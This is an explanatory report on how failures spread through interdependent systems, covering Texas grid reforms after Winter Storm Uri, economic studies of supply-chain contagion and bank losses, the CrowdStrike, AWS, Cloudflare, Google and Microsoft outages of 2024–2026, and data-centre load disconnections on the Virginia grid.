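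A Texas law of June 2021 requires power stations, and the gas facilities that supply them, to prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections. The state must also map which gas facilities the power stations depend on, so that utilities can avoid cutting off electricity to those facilities. Only gas facilities that are ready to run in a weather emergency can count as critical, which gives owners a reason to prepare.

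The price rules also changed. The cap is now $5,000 per MWh, according to the Dallas Express. Locke Lord's *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders During Winter Storm* (2024) explains that the court reversed a lower court in June 2024 and upheld the 2021 orders. A newer rule sets the price at the cap whenever a supply shortage forces ERCOT to cut off customers, according to Curriden (2024), in *Court Rejects Billion-Dollar Legal Challenge to PUC Rates During Winter Storm Uri*. Regulators have made their emergency decision automatic. This removes the error in the formula, but a utility's bills can jump without anyone first considering whether it can pay.

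Since then, ERCOT has met higher winter demand than in 2021 without ordering blackouts, at about 74,000 MW in December 2022, 78,000 MW in January 2024 and 80,000 MW in February 2025. In the December 2022 storm, gas production fell sharply in other parts of the country, and utilities in the southeastern United States had to cut off customers. This comparison suggests that the Texas repairs helped, as did many new solar farms and batteries. But none of these storms brought Texas extreme cold and ice for as long as in 2021, so the link between gas and electricity has not yet faced the same strain.

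## Supply chains: how one firm's stoppage reaches its customers and their banks

Most of the economic damage in Texas came from shortages of power, gas and water rather than unpaid bills. Nearly every firm depends on suppliers that can also stop delivering. Economists have measured how far such stoppages spread by tracking the customers of firms disrupted by an earthquake, storms and a cyberattack. Newer studies use tax records to estimate how much of the damage would reach banks.

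### A €40 part that stops a fire engine

A missing input can stop far more output than its price suggests, because the price mostly reflects what the input costs to make, not what a customer loses without it. Suppose a small firm sells a rubber seal for €40. A second firm puts one seal in each of its €10,000 water pumps, and a third puts one pump in each of its €400,000 fire engines. Each firm sells 50 units a month. No one else makes the seal, and nobody has any in stock. If a flood closes the seal maker for a month, the other two firms have to stop as well.

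The losses would be much smaller if firms could make up for a missing input by using more of the others. Suppose seals account for 0.5% of the pump maker's input spending, and pumps for about 3% of the fire-engine maker's. Losing the seals would then cut pump output by 0.5% and fire-engine output by about 0.015%.

| | Sales lost in a month if nothing can replace the seal | Sales lost if other inputs can replace it |
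|---|---|---|
| Seal maker | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Pump maker | €500,000 | €2,500 |
| Fire-engine maker | €20 million | about €3,000 |

Economists use both assumptions. Under the first, called a Leontief production function, the scarcest essential input limits a firm's output. The second, called a linear production function, is clearly unrealistic when the missing input is a seal, but less so when it is printed brochures.

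Stocks and other suppliers put most real firms in between. With three weeks of seals in stock, the pump maker loses only one week of sales. If another firm can supply 60% of the seals, the pump maker loses 40% of its output. The stoppage can also reach firms that have all the inputs they need. While the fire-engine maker is closed, it buys no ladders, so the ladder maker loses sales too.

### An earthquake in Japan and storms in the United States

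Firms that trade with each other tend to do well or badly at the same time, so if sales fall at both, that doesn't prove that one fall caused the other. Natural disasters help separate cause from coincidence because they strike some firms for reasons unrelated to business.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 did most of their damage in four Japanese prefectures that produced only 4.6% of the country's output. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) traced the effects on firms elsewhere. They used a credit agency's records, which covered about half of all Japanese firms and named each firm's suppliers and customers, to compare firms by the number of supply links between them and the disaster area.

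In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among customers of firms in the disaster area than among more distant firms, and 2.8 points lower among those customers' own customers. It was also 3.1 points lower among suppliers of firms in the disaster area and 2.1 points lower among those suppliers' own suppliers. Carvalho and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, more than double the 0.21 points they estimated for an economy without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

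A common-cause failure may explain part of this. Schnell and Weinstein, whom Carvalho and colleagues cite, connect the long slump in Japanese industry to a large and lasting fall in energy output after the disaster. Carvalho and colleagues consider this explanation complementary to their own. A nationwide energy shortage would not by itself explain why firms with closer links to the disaster area did worse.

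Listed US firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used these reports to follow the customers of suppliers in counties hit by major natural disasters over about 30 years. The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and their share value fell by 1%. They did not make up the lost sales later. Customers showed no such loss when a disaster struck a supplier they weren't trading with at the time, which makes it unlikely that a general fall in demand caused the effect.

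The losses were significant only when the supplier's product was hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by the type of goods, the supplier's spending on research, and its number of patents. In those cases, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, as the ladder maker did in the example. Overall, each dollar of lost supplier sales cost customers $2.40 in sales. A customer's sales include the value of what it buys from suppliers, so the two amounts overlap and the loss of income was smaller than the loss of sales.

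### NotPetya and Maersk

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious software that irreversibly encrypted the data on infected computers. It entered through an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting, and spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies into their global networks.

At the Danish shipping company Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gate system shut down, and workers switched to paper. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It lost about $300 million, but its volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled the rest by hand. Customers of FedEx's European delivery business still faced delays six weeks later. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines.

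Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied eight listed companies that NotPetya disrupted, including these three, and identified 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They compared each one with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' ratio of profits to assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of its typical level. That adds up to $7.3 billion in lost profits, four times the $1.8 billion the eight companies reported losing. Some of the comparison firms may have won orders that the affected customers could not fill. If so, the $7.3 billion overstates the net loss to the economy.

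Customers lost profits if they had one to four suppliers in the disrupted supplier's industry, but not if they had five or more. Crosignani and colleagues also used confidential US loan records to follow 85 of the customers to their banks. The banks did not offer these customers more credit, but the customers drew more on their existing credit lines. They paid higher interest because the banks considered them more likely to default. They used this money and their own cash to keep up investment and employment.

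NotPetya combined a common-cause failure with a short cascade. The same malicious software stopped all eight companies. Their customers then went without deliveries and borrowed more from their banks to cover part of the cost.

Automation made the first stage possible. The software moved between networks without human help and collected passwords that let it into computers that already had the relevant security update. A shipping company with paper records could not have lost them at every port within hours. But AI played no part, and the harm came from losing automated systems, not from decisions those systems made. The failure also began with a deliberate attack, so it supports a focus on attackers at least as much as a focus on coupling.

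Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers, so the cascade ended earlier than the one after the Japanese earthquake, which spread at least two steps up and down the supply chain. Manual work, other suppliers, cash and bank credit all helped to absorb the shock. Most of the affected companies were also back at work within weeks, whereas a factory destroyed by a tsunami takes much longer to replace.

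### How the stoppage of one firm becomes a loss for banks

Researchers could observe only some of the links in these events. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, by Diem, Borsos and colleagues, uses value added tax records to map trade between the firms of an entire country. Older models treat each industry as one unit. Complexity Science Hub's *Supply chain data may provide a more accurate estimate of economic impact* explains that this hides which firms an outage would affect, since two firms in the same industry can have different suppliers and customers.

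Tabachová, Diem and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability*, combined such a map of Hungary with records of bank loans to firms. Their measure of the danger that one firm poses to banks involves four steps:

1. The firm stops. Its customers produce less for lack of inputs and its suppliers produce less for lack of orders. Their own customers and suppliers then cut back too, until output settles at a new level.
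2. Each firm loses profit equal to the share of output it has lost, multiplied by its revenue minus the cost of its materials.
3. A firm defaults if this loss uses up its capital or its short-term funds.
4. Banks lose everything they lent to the firms that default. The measure is the total loss as a share of all the banks' capital.

For example, if a firm that has revenue of €60 million and spends €40 million on materials loses 30% of its output, its profit falls by 30% of the €20 million difference, or €6 million. If it has only €5 million in capital, it defaults, and a bank that lent it €20 million loses more than three times as much as the firm did.

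The first step depends on how easily firms can replace a supplier. In the model, survey results determine which inputs are essential to each industry, and customers can replace a supplier with a small market share but not one with a large share. Otherwise, firms have no stocks and find no new suppliers. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Tabachová and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit. The assumption that banks recover nothing from a defaulting firm also increases the losses, as it does in Gai and Kapadia's model of banks.

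Under these assumptions, the failure of a single firm could cost Hungarian banks up to 22% of their capital, mostly through losses on loans to other firms. Supply-chain contagion multiplied the banks' expected losses from lending to firms by 5.2. Complexity Science Hub's *Model Reveals Supply Chain Risks Pose Major Threat to Financial Stability* points out that regulators usually look for firms with very large loans, and so could miss a firm that owes little but supplies something essential.

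A shock modelled on the start of the Covid-19 pandemic cost the banks 6% of their capital. Emergency funds for selected firms that were solvent but short of cash reduced the loss to 1%, at a cost of 0.5% of the banks' capital. The European governments that lent to power companies in 2022 relied on the same distinction between a cash shortage and a real loss.

Fialkowski, Diem and colleagues (2025) added the loans that Hungarian banks make to one another in *A data-driven econo-financial stress-testing framework*. They simulated 1,000 versions of the Covid-19 shock, keeping the total impact on each industry the same across versions but varying the impact on individual firms.

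| Losses included | Average loss of bank capital | Range over the 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that the shock itself makes default | 3.6% | 1.6–5.5% |
| Also firms that default through supply chains | 6.0% | 2.4–9.4% |
| Also losses on loans between banks | 6.6% | 2.6–10.3% |

Supply chains add about two thirds to the direct losses here, much less than the fivefold increase in the 2024 study. Contagion probably adds less in a pandemic because so many firms are already hurt directly. Loans between banks add little because Hungarian banks lend roughly ten times as much to firms as to each other. The wide ranges suggest that the total size of a shock predicts the banks' losses poorly unless we also know which firms it affects.

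Complexity Science Hub's *Supply Chain Crises Increase Banks’ Credit Risks by 70%* has a misleading title. The 70% is the increase in losses on loans between banks, and these losses are the smallest part of the total. The model also tracks losses only from firms to banks, so the damage could be greater if weakened banks then cut lending to healthy firms.

### How much depends on replacing suppliers

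These results depend strongly on the first step, as a study of carbon prices shows. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (Tabachová, Diem and colleagues, 2025) used data on 410,523 Hungarian firms to estimate which ones a carbon price would make unprofitable. At €45 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the firms that failed directly accounted for 1.3% of sales, and banks lost 1.2% of their capital.

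The researchers then let the failures spread under the two assumptions from the fire-engine example. If firms could fully replace missing inputs, the loss of output at a carbon price of €45 rose to 5.3%. If they could not replace essential inputs, the loss jumped from about 3% to more than 50% once the carbon price reached €30, and banks lost 43% of their capital. The two simulations used the same firms, loans and prices, and differed only in whether firms could replace essential inputs. The real outcome would probably be milder than either simulation, since firms know about carbon prices years in advance, but they would get no such warning of a cyberattack.

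The more extreme results don't fit experience well. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, applied a model of this type to similar data from Ecuador and identified 64 firms whose failure would reduce national production by more than 80%. Large firms sometimes close, but no country has lost four fifths of its output as a result. The Japanese earthquake disrupted thousands of firms and reduced growth by about half a percentage point. These models are more useful for finding firms that deserve attention than for predicting the size of a loss.

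Fialkowski and colleagues mainly studied what happens when two firms fail together. Usually the damage is close to the sum of the damage from each failure alone. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% caused more than four times that sum, and most of those had very little effect on the economy. But a targeted search found 28 pairs that could each stop more than 90% of national production, although none of the firms would stop more than 10% alone. In the worst case, two firms whose separate failures would reduce output by a total of 0.36% reduce it by 94% when they fail together, 257 times as much.

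These extreme cases arise when each firm is the other's substitute. In Ecuador's shrimp and crustacean supply chain, the failure of the largest cargo-handling firm reduced output by 6.5%, and the failure of the fifth largest reduced it by 0.2%. When both failed, output fell by 35%. But when the largest and second largest failed together, output fell by only 6.7%, so market share alone isn't enough to identify the dangerous pairs.

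### Stocks, substitutes and shared software

Real firms adapt by changing whom they trade with. An early version of the Japanese study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. Customers of companies that NotPetya disrupted were also more likely to find other suppliers in the same industry and to stop trading with the disrupted company.

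But such changes take time. Crosignani and colleagues cite a study of the Japanese earthquake by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, which found that firms could hardly replace missing inputs at all in the short run. US subsidiaries of Japanese companies suffered large drops in output in the months after the disaster, so any stocks they had were not enough. A company that keeps two days of parts instead of two weeks saves money every year, but it gives its buyers 12 fewer days to find another supplier. In Perrow's terms, lean inventories tighten the coupling between firms even if their suppliers stay the same.

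Shared software threatens a company's access to substitute suppliers more than it threatens its stocks of goods. When NotPetya hit Maersk, customers could turn to other shipping companies because most of them did not have the virus. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute partly to its computer systems not being fully integrated. Companies that connect their systems or adopt the same planning software may run more efficiently, but they become more likely to stop on the same day.

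This matters for the rare dangerous pairs in Ecuador. If two cargo handlers schedule their work with the same program, or with AI agents built on the same model, a single fault could stop both, and their customers would lose their supplier and its substitute at the same time.

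## The cloud and software outages of 2024 and 2025: many sectors with one supplier

Three outages in 2024 and 2025 showed that a fault in shared software can stop many organisations at once, even when they have no dealings with one another. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted its customers for more than 14 hours. Four weeks later Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019.

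### Two updaters and an empty record at AWS

Computers find one another on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which matches names to numerical addresses. DynamoDB, AWS's database service, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates constantly as machines fail and AWS adds capacity.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that control which machines receive traffic. The Planner regularly writes a new plan, and three copies of the Enactor put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

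Late on 19 October, two of the copies at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia got in each other's way. Suppose the plans have numbers:

1. The first copy took plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second copy quickly applied plan 150 everywhere.
3. The first copy finally reached the region's main address. It had checked its plan only once, at the start, so it overwrote plan 150 with plan 100.
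4. The second copy ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted plan 100, which was now in use.

At 23:48 Pacific time, this left the record with no addresses, so nothing could use it to make a new connection to the database. The deletion also blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25.

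This conflict required more than one Enactor, so the outage is a good example of Sagan's argument that backups can cause accidents. With only one Enactor, however, all updates would have stopped whenever it failed.

### Why recovery took so much longer than the repair

The repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more because other AWS services had developed problems of their own.

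The first was in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones. AWS's management software holds a "lease" on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check needs DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out. The failed attempts went back into the queue and added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the software, which had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

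New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a working connection. Automatic health checks removed these servers as faulty, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system. The overload triggered another safeguard, which moved traffic away from whole locations and took healthy machines out of use. Like the price formula in Texas, this safeguard was a sensible rule operating in a situation its designers hadn't planned for. Engineers turned it off at 9:36.

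| AWS service in Northern Virginia | What went wrong for customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Could not connect to the database | 2 h 52 min |
| Network Load Balancer | Some connections failed | 8 h 39 min |
| Connect, for call centres | Busy tones, failed calls, silence on the line | 13 h 24 min, with a partial recovery in between |
| EC2 | New servers failed to start or had no connection | 14 h 2 min |
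| Redshift, for data analysis | Some databases unavailable | 28 h 18 min |

Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some Redshift users in every AWS region could not run queries, because the service relied on a login system in Northern Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a different system supplied invalid account data.

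### CrowdStrike's extra field and Cloudflare's oversized file

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks, so if it crashes, it can bring down the whole computer. It receives frequent updates about new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software on customers' machines was designed to take 20 input fields, but the July update supplied 21. The software then tried to read beyond its permitted memory, which crashed the computer.

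Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD* reports about 8.5 million crashes and lists airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets among those affected. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download a fix and staff had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by then.

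Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 involved a machine-learning model. The model scores every request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can use the scores to decide which requests to block. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

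Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions caused the query behind the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it could hold at most 200. When the bad file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had received the change, so the file that went out every five minutes could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down. Lichfield's imaginary AI agents make the same mistake when they treat a flood of legitimate requests as an attack. At Cloudflare, the mistake delayed the repair. The first errors appeared shortly before 11:30 UTC, and engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24.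 They restored an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. This was one of the few times in these outages when a machine-learning system's output led directly to wrong decisions. The model had no sound input, but the rules that relied on its scores kept running. The wrong scores still did less damage than a crash, and Cloudflare's engineers moved two internal services to the older software to reduce the impact.

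The outage also disrupted the social network X and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report*. A company that uses an AI agent as a backup for another system may therefore depend on the same supplier for both.

### Outages in 2026

Large outages continued in 2026. In February, a clean-up program at Cloudflare wrongly treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to the network, a quarter of the total. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

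On 20 October an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. A misconfigured controller, which failed to check both the voltage and the position of an electrical breaker, worsened the failure. The incident lasted 7 hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 Google products (EconoTimes, *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region*, 2026). It disrupted card payments at the online bank Revolut. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) also lists the parcel carrier DPD and the property website Rightmove among those affected.

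In November, Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours. A fault had led its Teams service to switch its traffic to a gateway that also handled email. The gateway had a hidden software defect, and a separate problem had already cut its capacity by nearly 14%. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway's servers did not respond. The switch to backup equipment spread the failure, as in Lichfield's story, but within a single company.

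A telecommunications fault stopped flights across the United States on 13 November, and a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase a few days later. *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread speculation that AI was to blame. Microsoft denied that AI had played a part in its email outage, and JPMorgan blamed a technical bug. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials had no evidence that the failures were connected. Investigators were still examining the aviation fault, and a new router was the suspected cause. On the evidence so far, the timing of the email, aviation and banking failures was a coincidence, although it looked like a cascade.

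None of the companies or agencies involved has traced any of these outages to an AI agent that changed a live system. Most began with ordinary software and hardware faults, and the March outage began with an attack.

### Shared failures and failures that spread

| Outage | Organisations affected | Duration at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Airlines, hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | About 99% back after ten days |
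| AWS, October 2025 | Numerous financial firms, among many others | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | X, OpenAI, Anthropic | About 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 in all |
| Google, London, October 2026 | Revolut, Lloyds, HSBC, Royal Mail, DPD, Rightmove, courts, hospitals | 7 h 52 min |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI, Anthropic | 23 h 50 min |

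These are the suppliers' times, and a customer's disruption could be shorter or longer. AWS does not name the customers its outage affected. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an October 2025 cloud outage that hit many financial firms.

Nearly all the recorded disruption across sectors was common-cause failure. Airlines and hospitals, for example, stopped on the same day because they ran the same CrowdStrike software. The AWS outage included a cascade, in which a database failure stopped servers from starting and eventually disrupted call centres, but the cascade was among AWS's own services. Customers were disrupted because they all relied on AWS.

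The Google outage is the best example here of a failure that crossed sectors. It spread from the power supply to a data centre through a physical dependency, then to banks and parcel carriers at the same time because they shared a supplier. There is little sign that the banks' problems then stopped the carriers, or the reverse. During the JPMorgan delays, U.S. Bank warned that transactions involving another institution could be late even though its own systems were unaffected, but that effect stayed within finance.

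Second-round losses are easy to miss, however, because a hotel that loses bookings when an airline cancels flights won't appear on a list of affected companies. After NotPetya, such losses were an estimated four times the direct ones. The ratio should be lower for cloud outages, though it may not be zero, because NotPetya disrupted companies for much longer than a typical cloud outage lasts.

The available cost figures don't separate a company's own downtime from losses caused by its customers or suppliers. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million per hour. In a survey by the Uptime Institute, 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. A business would lose that much in just over three minutes at New Relic's average rate, so probably either a few very expensive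 outages raise the average or the two surveys cover very different businesses. One of Microsoft's partners spoke of "millions and millions of dollars" lost in November but gave no calculation.

The first annual report under the EU's digital resilience rules attributed only about a third of technology failures in finance to third-party suppliers, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Some of those suppliers may have served only one of the firms that reported a failure.

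### How automation spread the faults and people stopped them

Automation let each mistake reach a very large number of machines before anyone could notice it. If technicians had installed CrowdStrike's update by hand, those who saw the first few crashes would have warned the rest. But CrowdStrike and Cloudflare send updates out quickly to keep up with attackers, so slowing them down also carries a risk. A gradual release, which starts with a small share of machines, is somewhat slower but gives the company a chance to stop a faulty update before it reaches the rest.

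People ended the outages mostly by overriding the automation. AWS's engineers rebuilt the address record, limited the queues and switched off the traffic safeguard. Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect. It also planned to limit how much capacity its health checks could remove at once, similar to a circuit breaker. Cloudflare planned to add more switches for turning features off across its whole network and to check the files it generates itself more strictly.

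Such repairs depend on people who understand the system and still have access to it. Early in its recovery, AWS had to repair its own internal tools. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. An AI agent that managed these systems might diagnose a fault faster than the engineers did, but it would need access that did not depend on the failed service. It would also need to tell a fault from an attack, which Cloudflare's staff could not do at first.

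### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators used to address this risk mainly by requiring banks to manage their own suppliers. But a bank can't easily inspect a cloud company and has no reason to consider what would happen if its competitors lost the same service. The EU and the UK now also supervise some suppliers directly.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial supervisors had designated 19 critical suppliers by July 2026, according to the law firm Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. The supervisors assess whether these companies have suitable arrangements to keep their services resilient, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora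 third-party list*, report doubts about how much control this gives regulators over US cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

The UK regime came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury designated the first suppliers, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, only in July 2026. The Bank of England and two other regulators can collect information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The suppliers must also test their resilience and report major incidents. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (full list in Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).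 Google's London outage came three months after its designation. Supervision didn't prevent the cable fault behind it, but it is too soon to judge the regime.

Neither regime yet directly supervises specialist AI developers. *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that DORA could eventually cover them. UK financial firms already use outside suppliers' AI in 53% of their high-materiality systems, according to a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The figure combines all outside suppliers, so it doesn't show how many firms would fail if any one supplier did. Resilience rules are also designed mainly for services that stop, but an AI model can keep running while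 giving many firms the same bad answer.

Energy and logistics have no close equivalent to finance's rules on critical suppliers. The UK regulators' powers cover only a supplier's services to finance, so they can examine how Google's outage affected Lloyds but not how it affected Royal Mail. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets security and reporting duties for energy companies, transport companies and cloud providers, but it has no list of critical suppliers like DORA's. A UK bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services in those sectors.

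## Spain in 2025 and Virginia in 2026: automatic disconnection on the power grid

The cable fault in London spread from the power supply to Google's computers, but data centres can also disrupt the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia took nearly 4,000 MW of demand off the grid in about a minute and a half because their protective equipment reacted to a fault on one power line. The grid kept running. In April 2025, power plants in Spain had disconnected themselves when the voltage rose too high, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

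### Why equipment disconnects itself

Voltage that is too high can destroy insulation and electronics, and voltage that is too low can overheat motors and crash computers. Owners therefore install devices that disconnect electrical equipment when the voltage stays outside a set range for a set time. The equipment's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, called ride-through, depends largely on those settings.

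A cautious setting makes sense for a single machine, but when many machines disconnect at once, they change the voltage for all the others. Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up, so it rises when large customers disconnect. It can also rise when power plants disconnect, if they were absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage.

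Suppose a fault raises the voltage on a 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to 440 kV. Ten generators are connected, and each one that disconnects raises the voltage by another 1 kV.

| Voltage at which the ten generators disconnect | What happens | Final voltage |
|---|---|---|
| All at 440 kV | All ten leave at once | 450 kV |
| 0.5 kV apart, from 440 to 444.5 kV | One leaves, then two, then four, then the last three | 450 kV |
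| 2 kV apart, from 440 to 458 kV | One leaves | 441 kV |

With identical settings, the ten generators have a common-cause failure, because none of them causes another to disconnect. With settings 0.5 kV apart, the same loss happens as a cascade. Only the widely spaced settings stop it.

### Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m., part of a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled loose from its metal sleeve. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a detailed timeline and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. Dominion thinks badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. The line's protection worked correctly and cut off the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, at most a twentieth of a second.

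The line then tried to switch itself back on. Utilities program lines to do this because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, soon clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused a new one:

- 07:56:09: The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again.
- 07:56:25 to 07:56:30: Each end of the line tries again and fails.
- 07:56:33: Data centres move 2,970 MW of load to backup power.
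- 07:57:25 to 07:57:30: The last attempts fail, and the line stays off.
- 07:57:40: Data centres move another 1,099 MW to backup power.

According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several nearby states, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second wave. If so, the event included a small cascade. But the second wave came only ten seconds after the line's last failed attempt to reconnect, so the repeated dips in voltage may have contributed.

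The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM and Dominion give the total as roughly 3,800 MW, and neither explains the difference. PJM's load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 MW in its own area. Some of the load lost in the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second. But the timing doesn't fit this well, because PJM recorded its lowest load at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline.

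Dominion's area lost about 22% of its load, but PJM as a whole lost less than 4%. The surplus power raised the frequency from about 60 to 60.092 hertz. Within 30 seconds, the flow of power from PJM to its neighbours rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW, so the neighbouring grids took most of the surplus at first. PJM's operators told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes the standard allows. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

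The event could have been larger. Dominion puts the maximum loads of its two main data centre clusters at about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, although they may not peak at the same time.

### July 2024: three dips in a minute

Virginia had an earlier incident on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on another 230 kV line and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own protection systems, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of it.

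Attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, but each dip lasted only 42 to 66 milliseconds. A data centre normally survives such a dip on batteries, which take over instantly and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff there usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

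NERC learned from the owners that many sites also counted voltage dips. After repeated dips, typically three within a minute, a site switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

Both automatic systems followed reasonable rules. The utility's system tries to reconnect a line after a fault because the fault may clear, while the data centres disconnect after repeated dips because these may signal worse to come. If the line had been set to try reconnecting only once, there would have been two dips, and a scheme that counts to three would not have acted. In July 2026 the data centres again disconnected during a series of reconnection attempts. It is not clear from the preliminary findings whether the counting scheme was responsible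 that time.

People in the industry disagree about what to call this fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that the data centres were "too sensitive" to voltage. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine by an engineer at AWS, argues that the 2024 loss came from two protection systems that nobody had coordinated. The engineer writes that companies copied the same designs from site to site, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". The disagreement affects the remedy. Less sensitive equipment would help with any dip, but utilities could also reduce the number of dips by changing how their lines reconnect. NERC recommends that utilities take data centres into account when they program those reconnections.

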